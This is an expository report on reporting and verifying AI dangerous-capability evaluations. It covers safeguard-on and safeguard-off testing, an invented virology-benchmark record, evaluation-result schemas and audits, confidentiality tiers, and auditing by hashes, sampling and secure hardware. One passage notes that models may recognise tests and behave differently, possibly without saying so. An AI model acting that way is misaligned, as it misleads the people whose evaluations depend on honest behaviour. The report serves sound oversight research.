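A developer can test a model without its safeguards, with them, or both ways. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for publishing both results. The result without safeguards approximates what an attacker could get by bypassing them, training them away or stealing the model. The result with safeguards indicates whether a restricted version, such as a monitored chat service, refuses dangerous requests.

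| | Safeguards refuse dangerous requests | Safeguards often fail |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Restricted access may be safe, but open weights are not | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

With only one of these results, a reader can't tell which of two cells in this table applies. If A reports only that its protected model refused every question, the model might be harmless, or it might be dangerous once someone gets around the refusals. If A reports only that its unprotected model did badly, readers don't learn whether the safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

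Evaluators also need to explain precisely what they mean by "without safeguards". Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models as tested "without guardrails" even though the models still refused requests. Similarly, in SecureBio's test of Astra, OpenAI had turned off the separate classifiers, but the model itself still declined some questions. A score from that set-up falls between the two results that Bowen and colleagues want.

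The unprotected version doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better with safeguards than without on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. A developer that tested only the unprotected version would have underestimated the model on those tests. The result with safeguards gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because new ways around them keep appearing.

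### One result with its record filled in

Suppose A's system card reports "Virology troubleshooting: 62%, below our threshold of 70%." The table lists the test conditions that this line omits. All the details in this example are invented.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Items | Version 1.2 of A's benchmark, with 200 questions: 140 for tuning and 60 for the reported test |
| Checkpoint | Saved on March 14; A released a later checkpoint in May and did not run this test on it |
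| Safeguards | Off: a version trained not to refuse, with no classifiers |
| Harness and scaffold | Inspect, with the commit hash recorded; a search tool that could not reach the benchmark |
| Elicitation | 12 prompts tried on the tuning questions; the best one used for the test; high reasoning effort, temperature 1 |
| Limits | 16,000 tokens per answer; five attempts per question |
| Raw outputs | All answers and grading decisions stored |
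| Grading | A named model from another developer, with a marking scheme; two virologists checked 29 answers and agreed with 27 of the marks |
| Exclusions | Two questions whose answers the virologists disputed, leaving 58 |
| Summary number | Average over attempts: 180 correct out of 290, or 62%; 95% confidence interval from 52% to 72% |
| Other results | 45 of 58 questions solved at least once, or 78%; with safeguards on and no attempt to bypass them, 32 of 290 attempts correct, or 11% |
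| Threshold | 70%, the average score of 12 virologists, chosen before the test |

A second team could now reproduce the result if it had access to the March checkpoint. Otherwise, it could still ask A for the stored answers and regrade them to check the figure of 180 out of 290.

The full record also makes A's conclusion look much less secure. The confidence interval extends above the 70% threshold, so the model might exceed it on similar questions. If A had counted a question as solved when any of the five attempts succeeded, the score would have been 78%. That score is more relevant if an attacker could ask several times and recognise the right answer, though a novice might not recognise it. A must also show that the March score still applies to the checkpoint it released in May.

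### What a complete record cannot guarantee

A second team could follow this record exactly, get 62% again, and still learn little about whether A's model would help someone make a biological weapon. The questions might cover techniques that such a person would never need, or test only written knowledge when the real obstacle is hands-on laboratory work. Repeating the test can't reveal either problem. The International Network warns that automated grading creates pressure to test abilities that a machine can easily score, even when evaluators care about something else.

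McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a system card can satisfy their STREAM standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it contains enough information for readers to notice the flaws. They therefore advise against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. For example, a complete record of Meta's cyber tests might have led a skilled reader to suspect weak elicitation, but only testing with a new set-up could show how well the model could do.

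Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any sign in a model's answers that it recognised the test, but cautions that a model may do so without mentioning it. Two teams using the same recognisable questions could therefore get similar scores that don't reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use.

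## How does machine-readable reporting work, and what does it reveal?

A person can read the table that completes A's virology result, but the same table in a PDF would be hard for software to interpret. The PDF stores "62%" as characters at a position on a page, so a program has to infer from the surrounding text which model the number describes and what it measures. In a structured record, every value has a fixed name. A program can look up the temperature in the field called `temperature` and find either a number or nothing.

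An analyst can search thousands of machine-readable results at once, for example for every score measured at a temperature of 1. A program can check each record as it arrives and reject one that gives a score of 62 on a scale from 0 to 1. It can also compare two results for the same model and benchmark and list the settings that differ. Someone could do all this by hand for a few system cards, but Batzner and colleagues point out that large analyses can require weeks of data preparation before any research begins.

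### The Every Eval Ever schema

Batzner and colleagues' cost estimates and HELM rerun draw on Every Eval Ever, a database they built to give evaluation results a common format. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* describes it as a project of a research community with more than 500 members. By May 4, 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats.

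A schema is a list of the fields a record may contain, with rules for each. Every Eval Ever stores each run as a file in JSON, a text format of named values. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes four blocks of fields in the schema. Contributors can also add data on individual items.

In the source block, one field records whether the developer or an independent party ran the evaluation, and another records whether the result was copied from a paper or leaderboard or came directly from an evaluation run. If a student copies A's 62% from its system card, the result is still first-party, but readers can see that the student had only the published number.

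The model block contains a standard identifier for the model and how the evaluator accessed it, either through a hosting company or with software on the evaluator's own machines. The configuration block holds settings such as the temperature and token limit and, for agents, the tools and sandbox. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, because if the software filled in a common default, readers couldn't tell a real setting from a guess.

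The results block gives each score and states whether higher or lower is better. A score of 0.31, for example, is good on a toxicity test but poor on a coding test. The block can also give the range of possible scores and a measure of uncertainty. Contributors can store ratings such as Low, Medium and High as numbered levels, which might suit the risk ratings in developers' safety policies.

An optional companion file has one line for each question, with the prompt, the model's answer, the score and any error, such as a refusal or a timeout. For an agent, it holds the whole exchange, including tool calls. A second team needs this file to regrade answers and compare results item by item.

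Each line can also have a hash, a short code that software computes from the question and its reference answer. Identical text produces the same code, so a program can match questions across two runs even if the harnesses number them differently. In the HELM rerun, the two sets of product listings shared no hashes, which showed that the scores were not comparable.

The schema works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports tests of several agents working together. According to a comment in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, it also had no way to mark an entry as an average across a suite of benchmarks. An entry such as "Mean win rate" has the same structure as a benchmark result, so a program that averages every entry would count some tests twice.

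### Converters and validation

Few evaluators would fill in all these fields by hand, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the logs of three widely used harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

An Inspect log is a structured record of the task, dataset, software versions, generation settings, steps in the evaluation plan, scores, and a trace of every sample. If another model graded the answers, the log can also record which model it was and its instructions. The converter copies much of this into the shared format and infers some details, such as which company hosted the model. A team that wants to reproduce an Inspect run should therefore ask for the original log. The converted record is more useful for comparing the run with one from HELM.

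HELM spreads similar information over several files. If the optional file of summary statistics is missing, the converted record may contain no overall score. More worryingly, when an item has no numeric score, the lm-eval-harness converter enters a zero and marks the answer as incorrect, even though the schema's general rule is to leave unknown values out. A fault in the log could then look like a wrong answer from the model.

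After conversion, validation software checks that a record has the required fields, that each value is of the right type, and that fields with a fixed list of options use one of them. Contributors can run these checks on their own machines, and a bot can run them again when someone submits the record. A maintainer then reviews the record. The software can detect a missing model name, but not a value mistyped as 0.26 instead of 0.62.

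### Repeated and incorrect records

Each run gets a random identifier, so the database can hold both of LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores, and each record lists the harness that produced its score. If the identifier were based on the model, benchmark and settings, a faithful reproduction would have the same identifier as the original and look like a copy of it.

The disadvantage is that one result can enter the database twice, for instance through two leaderboards that both copied it. The validation software warns about likely duplicates but accepts them. An analyst who doesn't remove them could mistake a single measurement for two that agree.

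Nobody can edit a record after the maintainers accept it, because other people's analyses may depend on it. Under a proposed procedure, someone who finds a small error would submit a new record, and the old one would stay in place with a link to its replacement. Maintainers would mark a record based on faulty data as retracted but wouldn't delete it. The maintainers had not used this procedure when Batzner and colleagues wrote their paper, because nobody had yet disputed a contribution. They don't plan to rule on which of two valid runs is correct.

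### Partial records

The schema requires very few fields, and contributors leave many of the others blank. The table gives the average share of records in which a field is filled, counting each of the 31 formats equally.

| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
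| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

Reporting looks less complete when every result is counted equally, with the hosting platform unknown or missing for more than 98% of results because the largest sources rarely give it. The website alphaXiv, which hosts discussion of research papers, accounts for 71% of all results.

A stricter schema would have produced a much smaller database with better records. Accepting partial records keeps results whose missing details nobody could now fill in, and analysts can still filter out those that lack a setting they need. But the total of more than 200,000 results is a poor guide to how many another team could reproduce.

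### A biology result in this format

The shortened record below puts A's invented virology result into version 0.2.2 of the schema.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "virology/developer-a_model-x-0314/1773964800",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1773964800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Developer A",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
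  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model X, March 14 checkpoint",
    "id": "developer-a/model-x-0314",
    "developer": "Developer A"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Virology troubleshooting",
    "source_data": {
      "dataset_name": "Virology troubleshooting 1.2",
      "source_type": "other"
    },
    "metric_config": {
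      "metric_name": "Accuracy, mean of five attempts",
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.621 },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 1, "max_tokens": 16000 }
    }
  }]
}
```

The long number is the time A created the record, in seconds since the start of 1970. The source type "other" marks a private dataset. The record has every top-level field that the schema requires, yet a reader couldn't use it to judge whether the model is dangerous. For that, A would need to add these entries from its fuller record: the state of the safeguards, how the tested checkpoint relates to the released one, the elicitation, the best-of-five result, the human baseline and the threshold. A would also need to add the number of refusals and who may see the private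 questions, which the fuller record lacks.

Developer A could put these entries in a free-form section called `additional_details`, where people could read them. But if Developer A writes "safeguards: off" and Developer B writes "mitigations: none", a search for one phrase won't find the other. Agreed field names would solve this. Batzner and colleagues accept a new field if someone already reports it, most contributors consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others are likely to be able to report it. The state of the safeguards would probably qualify, since some system cards already describe it.

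### How Evaluation Cards computes its signals

A database of partial records is more useful if readers can see what each record lacks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine the records from Every Eval Ever with public information about models and with benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and repositories. They then compute four signals, which they chose after interviewing 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

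The software first has to match names, because "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" may refer to the same model. It also splits each result into its parts, to keep a score on a mathematics benchmark's algebra questions separate from the overall score. The basic unit for most signals is a combination of one model, one benchmark or part of a benchmark, and one metric.

The reproducibility signal looks for two settings, the temperature and the token limit. For agent tests, it also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Let pop(f) be 1 if field f is filled and 0 if it is blank. The signal is

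G = 1 − pop(f₁) × pop(f₂) × …,

so a single blank makes the product zero and sets G to 1, which flags a gap.

The completeness signal covers 28 fields about each benchmark, including its goals, scoring rules and limitations. A field gets a score s of 1 if it is filled, 0 if it is blank, and a fraction if only some of its parts are filled. The signal is the average,

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28.

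The provenance signal is a set of labels that show whether the developer or someone else reported the score, whether others have reported it too, and which risks the benchmark concerns.

The comparability signal appears when two or more scores for the same combination are too far apart:

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05.

For example, GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The software flags this because the scores differ by 14.2% of the scale. The software makes the same comparison between one organisation's set-ups and between different organisations, and lists any settings known to differ.

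These signals measure reporting, and they are easy to satisfy. A's short record would pass the reproducibility check because it includes a temperature and a token limit, even though it omits the prompt and the harness version. The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B could also pass, despite coming from different harnesses.

The list of details contributors should provide may be growing. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* asks developers for the same few settings as the paper. The Coalition's description of the project adds the reasoning budget, the version of the harness, how the test handles long contexts, the test set and the number of attempts. With those additions, the signal would come much closer to covering what a second team needs.

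### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their main figures have several different denominators.

| Finding | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field missing | 48,698 (96.5%) | 50,461 model-benchmark-metric combinations |
| Basic fields filled in developers' own reports | 0.0% on average | 180 model-benchmark pairs that both sides reported |
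| Basic fields filled in third-party reports | 16.6% on average | The same 180 pairs |
| Only one reporting party | 98.2% | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 7.2% | The 1.8% of pairs with several parties |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 (51.9%) | 181 metric groups with several organisations |

The token limit is missing for 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature for 93.9%. The evaluation plan and limits are always missing for agent benchmarks, where such details matter most.

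A field may be blank in the database even if the evaluator disclosed the setting. One record in the paper, taken from HELM's public leaderboard, lists the harness version and hosting platform as "unknown" and shows no temperature or token limit. HELM's own run files have fields for temperature and token limit, and the Every Eval Ever converter reads them. Whoever copied the leaderboard had less information than HELM did. The 96.5% figure is therefore a good measure of what database users can find, but it may overstate how much evaluators failed to record or publish.

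The comparison of developers with third parties has the same weakness. Both groups reported the same 180 pairs, so the gap between 0.0% for developers and 16.6% for third parties can't come from developers choosing different models or benchmarks. But some of it could come from how the scores were entered. When an independent evaluator uploads a log, the temperature is filled in automatically, while a score copied from a developer's announcement has no temperature unless someone finds it and types it in. Even the third parties left about five in six of the fields blank.

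If only one party has reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, very few of these public results repeat another organisation's test of the same model on the same benchmark, so they show little sign of wasted effort. Organisations mostly reuse benchmarks to test different models. Private tests could follow a different pattern.

The last two figures in the table measure different things, although Reuel and colleagues present them as equivalent. About 900 pairs have several reporting parties, and 7.2% of them, or about 65, have at least one metric on which the scores diverge. Only 181 groups had scores that the software could compare, so apparently at least about 700 of the 900 pairs had no shared metric. HELM, for instance, reports its MMLU-Pro metric as "COT correct", which the software keeps separate from ordinary accuracy. When organisations reported comparable scores, the scores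 differed by more than the threshold about half the time. Disagreement looks rare at 7.2% mainly because that percentage includes so many pairs that the software could not compare.

Even the 51.9% figure needs caution, because the software applies the same threshold to every test, regardless of sampling error. On A's test of 58 questions, three more correct answers would raise the score by 5.2 points, enough for a flag. On a test of 10,000 questions, a 4-point gap would not be flagged, even though it would almost certainly have a cause other than chance.

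Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type and found that the software matched 98.3% of model names correctly, 86.7% of metric names and only 77.4% of benchmark names. Merging two different benchmarks creates false disagreements, while splitting one benchmark into two makes reporting by several parties look rarer than it is. The software also merges compressed versions of a model with the original, although compression can change the model's answers.

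One of the paper's most striking examples may be such an error. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the evaluation organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the example omits the size each organisation tested, so the two scores may well belong to different models.

The median benchmark scores 10.7% for completeness, or 3 of the 28 fields, mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the language model. Among the benchmarks on which organisations had tested GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The low median doesn't necessarily mean that most benchmarks are poorly documented, because the original papers may document those without a description well.

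The corpus also consists mostly of public benchmarks and overrepresents English-language tests and frontier-scale models. Only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. The safety figure leaves out developer-only tests that aren't in the corpus, such as a developer's private virology questions, so it isn't evidence that outsiders check most dangerous-capability tests.

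### Community Evals and Croissant

Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open models and datasets, has a simpler system. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a benchmark's page can now host its own leaderboard and automatically collect scores from model pages. The benchmark's owner specifies the test in a file based on Inspect's format. Because the site keeps a history of every file, readers can see when someone changed a score.

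According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a result needs only the name of the dataset, the task and the score. The date, the source and notes such as "no-tools" are optional. A minimal entry contains about as much information as a line in a system card, but software can read it. Contributors can add a link to a fuller record. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a score to the model's page with a link to the original.

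Hugging Face and the EvalEval Coalition use "verified" differently. On Hugging Face, the badge means that someone ran the evaluation with Inspect on Hugging Face's own computing service. The Coalition offers a check mark to organisations that submit results through their official accounts. The check mark is evidence only of who submitted a score, so an organisation could still get it after submitting a wrong one.

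Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, covers an earlier stage of an evaluation by helping software find and load the right data. Its open development process was a model for Every Eval Ever. The related Croissant Tasks format describes tasks. A second team needs a precise description of the task, but the team also needs a record of which model attempted the task, with what settings, and how well the model did.

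### Do frontier developers submit their results?

The published figures don't show that any frontier developer has submitted dangerous-capability results in one of these formats. In May 2026, Batzner and colleagues listed the source organisations for the results in Every Eval Ever. Google DeepMind accounted for 108 results, or 0.05% of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. The list doesn't show which benchmarks Google DeepMind's results cover, and the source of a result may not be the organisation that submitted it.

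A separate list of 411 results for OpenAI and 152 for Anthropic can mislead, because these are evaluations that someone ran through the companies' hosted services. Similarly, 27 of the GPT-5 results in Evaluation Cards are first-party, including scores on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI originally reported them, but others may have copied them into the database.

Evaluation Cards also covers some public cyber benchmarks, such as Cybench and CyberGym, so the format can already hold results relevant to dangerous capabilities. But developers' most important tests are more often private or specially adapted, and developers report those mainly in system cards. A developer that uses Inspect for such a test would already have most of a structured record and could convert it with little work.

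### What a format can't supply

This suggests that formatting effort isn't the main obstacle to reporting dangerous-capability results. A developer may want to hide its elicitation methods from competitors, keep test questions out of future training data, or avoid drawing attention to a poor result. A better schema removes none of these reasons for withholding information. Batzner and colleagues accept that companies may still leave out settings for their proprietary systems.

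The objection is much weaker for routine settings. Disclosing that a virology test allowed 16,000 tokens per answer wouldn't help anyone make a virus and would reveal little to a competitor. If evaluators omit such details because nobody asks for them or because copying them is tedious, a standard field and an automatic converter can help. The audit can't show how often those are the reasons, but some third-party records include these settings, so publishing them is practical.

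A machine-readable format also makes omissions easier to count. The EvalEval Coalition treats a blank field as "a claim not made" and displays it next to the fields that contributors filled in. A regulator or customer could use the blanks as a list of questions for the developer. But this pressure might lead some developers to withhold scores, because Evaluation Cards flags a score published without its temperature setting, and a developer can avoid the flag by not publishing the score. Counting blanks would work better if developers also had to list every relevant test, including those whose results stay private.

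As with STREAM, a complete record can describe a poor evaluation, and developers could present a high completeness score as a sign of quality. Partly because of this risk, Reuel and colleagues don't assign grades or pass marks.

Structured records could still be useful for results that developers don't publish. A developer and a government institute could exchange full records of their runs on the same checkpoint, and software could find the questions where their results differed. Every Eval Ever keeps summaries and item-level data in separate files, so the developer could give the institute both but publish only the summary.

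## What has to stay confidential, and can a result still be checked?

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything a second team would need to reproduce a result. Which part of the record they withhold, and who can still see it, depends on the reason.

| Reason | Missing from the public record | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | Questions, answer key, raw outputs, details of the threat | Government agencies, vetted experts |
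| Contamination | Questions, answer key, outputs that repeat them | Anyone who keeps them out of training data |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Names of targets, logs of successful attacks | Whoever can fix the weakness |
| Trade secrets | Checkpoint, scaffold code, elicitation, training data | Contractors and regulators bound to secrecy |
| Competition law | Nothing, but competitors may not exchange some of it | Regulators, independent evaluators |

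Hazardous content is the hardest to deal with because it stays hazardous. A good answer to a question about growing a dangerous virus could help someone grow one, whichever model wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) also warns of attention hazards, where a report gives no instructions but makes people aware of a way to cause harm.

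Contamination is a reason to keep even harmless questions confidential, because a model's score no longer measures its ability if the model has trained on them. This reason no longer applies once the benchmark is retired. Until then, sharing the questions with another developer is riskier than sharing them with a government institute, because the developer trains models.

Secrecy about unpatched vulnerabilities should be temporary, but patches can take a long time. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models found in open-source software and knew of patches for only 629. A cyber result that depends on unpatched vulnerabilities could stay partly secret for months.

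Trade secrecy covers the scaffold and the elicitation methods, which can change a score more than almost anything else in the record. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, even in private. Sharing a score for a released model probably poses little legal risk, but results for an unreleased one could reveal a company's product plans. An independent body could receive results from two rival companies without showing either company the other's.

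### The Forum's three tiers for biology

The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its March 2025 guidance sorts information from biology tests by who should see it.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, broad methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
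| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation |
| 3 | The developer and, where they need it for a decision, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

These are defaults, and the results can change them. For example, a developer should normally name the model it tested, but perhaps not if the test uncovered a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The Forum would let a developer share such a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

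Suppose Developer A follows this guidance for its private virology benchmark. The public learns which model A tested, that it scored 62% on questions about laboratory problems, and what a harmless example question looks like. A competitor in the trusted network can also learn which prompts A used and that A tested a version trained not to refuse. By default, the competitor doesn't get A's questions, because they are a private dataset, but it can try A's prompts on its own questions, which would be a replication. Only someone with access to both closed tiers, such as an outside evaluator or a national security agency, could reproduce the 62%, and they would also need the checkpoint.

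The Forum leaves some room here. It suggests that evaluators might sometimes share private test sets through trusted networks, including the Forum itself.

The tiers make results difficult to reproduce even on a public benchmark. Anyone can download ProtocolQA's questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but the details of a developer's elicitation still belong in the middle tier. An outsider who got a lower score than the developer couldn't tell whether the developer had made a mistake or just used better prompts.

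The Forum reports that many of the experts it consulted wanted developers to disclose elicitation details publicly, but there wasn't enough consensus to put this in the first tier. Disclosure helps readers interpret and reproduce a score, but it could also help malicious users get more out of a model. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation or the general techniques they used, such as giving the model tools. Nobody could reproduce a result from the number of hours, but it would give readers some idea of the developer's effort.

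Under the STREAM standard, developers should describe elicitation in the system card itself, so a developer with a sensitive test can't fully follow both STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. The Forum called its tiers preliminary, but its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes no revised version.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

Some experts argue that a developer should disclose more in every category if it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The details of a test that found nothing dangerous should be less hazardous, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

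This makes sense because weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is, but publishing the details may be more hazardous than the result suggests. Questions and prompts that brought out nothing dangerous in one model might work on its successor, and a developer can't withdraw them once they are public. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the argument applies mainly to tests for novel weapons, where the thresholds are still open. Those tests probably contain some of the most sensitive material, so a developer might reasonably give the extra detail to government experts instead of the public.

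### What the Forum's members share

The middle tier is only useful if companies can exchange what it contains. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all of the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The second is threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate models. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as abilities related to biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

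The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds. Its examples were collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members.

Evaluation results are not a separate category, but the agreement probably allows members to share a finding that a model can help with a biological weapon, since that would seem to count as a capability of concern. The update gives no example of one company sending another its scores. It mentions test data only once, in describing how the Forum used the agreement to develop resources, including "related evaluation datasets", on prompts that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes. This is evidence that members worked together on test data, but not that any member gave another its private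 test. Anthropic has described SecureBio's virology test as shared among developers through the Forum, but the test came from an outside supplier, and sharing it may not have involved the agreement.

The agreement also restricts how recipients use the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may use it to inform their own benchmarks and red-teaming, but only to find and reduce safety and security risks. Developer B could therefore add A's jailbreaks to its own tests. This helps developers borrow each other's methods more than it helps them rely on each other's results.

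The Forum acknowledges that unclear law can undermine sharing, and that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. A high score for an unreleased model could raise all three fears, even though it may be the result other developers most want to know.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A reader who can't see a test may still want to know that the developer didn't change it after seeing the score. A can provide this assurance with a hash, the kind of short code that Every Eval Ever uses to match questions. Before the test, A puts the questions, marking scheme and planned settings into one file and computes

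h = H(file ‖ r),

where H is the hash function, r is a long random number, and ‖ means that A joins the two together. A publishes h and keeps the file and r secret. After the test, it does the same with the log of answers. Later, A can give an auditor the files and random numbers, and the auditor recomputes the codes. If A has changed even one character, the codes won't match. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the file from its code or find a second file with the same code.

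The random number stops people from guessing the result. If A hashed only the text "62%", anyone could hash every percentage from 0% to 100% and see which code matched.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes, or fingerprints, for software vulnerabilities that its models find. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview were still unpatched on April 7, 2026, so Anthropic could not safely publish them to support its claims. By November, the ledger had 7,349 hashes. When the disclosure period for a vulnerability ends, Anthropic reveals the affected project and the type of flaw, and readers can check the published details against the hash. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger with a label, so Anthropic can't quietly drop findings that turn out to be wrong.

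The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence, because Anthropic says they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. For an evaluation, a hash is mainly useful for establishing the order of events, so A should register its hash with a third party that records the time.

A fingerprint also can't show that a file is genuine. A could invent a log and hash it, or hash ten versions of a test and later reveal only the one that gave the best result. Evidence from people who have seen the secret material is stronger. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 94.2% of those. The rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic engaged the firms and gives priority to the more serious vulnerabilities.

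### Opening a random sample

A could also let outsiders inspect part of the test. The Forum's guidance and STREAM both ask for an example question, but the developer chooses it. The check would be better if someone else chose the sample at random after A had published the test's fingerprint.

For this, A needs a fingerprint that lets it reveal one question at a time. It hashes each question with its own random number, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With 200 questions, A can prove that a particular question belongs to the set by revealing the question, its random number and eight other hashes.

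The same method works for graded answers. A reported 180 correct answers out of 290, or 62%, with a threshold of 70%. Suppose A had wrongly marked 29 correct answers as incorrect, so that the true score was 209 out of 290, or 72%. If an auditor checks m answers at random, the chance of finding at least one of the false marks is

1 − C(261, m) / C(290, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m answers from n. With five answers, the minimum number of samples that developers must give the EU's AI Office, the chance is 41%. With 20 answers it is 89%. The auditor can do better by looking only at the 110 answers that A marked as incorrect, since a developer that wants its model to look safe has no reason to mark wrong answers as right. Five of those would reveal a false mark 79% of the time.

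A sample is evidence about the quality of the questions and the grading, but it can't show that the answers came from the model A named. If A publishes the sampled questions, later models may train on them, which would make the test less reliable. Only a vetted auditor should see the dangerous questions.

### Running the test in secure hardware

Secure hardware can establish that a particular model was the one tested, which fingerprints and samples can't. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operating system can't read or change. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, so someone can check remotely what is running.

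Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a secret test on a secret model in such an environment:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the code that runs the test.
2. The secure environment starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a measurement of the software together with the key.
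3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The environment decrypts and hashes both, and runs the test in a sandbox.
5. The environment releases one overall score. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the environment publishes the statement in a public log.

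A customer can later connect to another secure environment and check that it runs a model with the same hash.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because this hardware had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU.

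The paper reports that the secure environment costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but its own prices suggest a ratio of about 48. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on a GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 in the secure environment, so 21.7 is the ratio for the ordinary processor. The secure environment processed 1.84 tokens per second, about 110 times slower than the GPU. If all of A's 290 attempts used their full limit of 16,000 tokens, they would take 29 days at that speed and about six hours on the GPU.

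Most of this overhead came from running the model without a GPU, and newer hardware removes that problem, so speed is no longer a strong objection to attested tests. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's secure mode for GPUs slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, this technology didn't support several GPUs working together, which the largest models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, on the Blackwell generation, the secure area can include several GPUs and the encrypted links between them.

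A bigger problem is that everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. In the prototype, this is Amazon, which is a member of the Forum and develops AI models itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. Readers could then rely on the result from whichever manufacturer they trusted, but a flaw in any manufacturer's hardware could expose the model or the questions.

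The researchers also expect memory encryption to protect against someone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* disagrees, arguing that such environments are designed to resist software attacks and that users must assess the physical location separately. A developer that tests its model in its own data centre has physical access, so an attestation from someone else's data centre would be more convincing.

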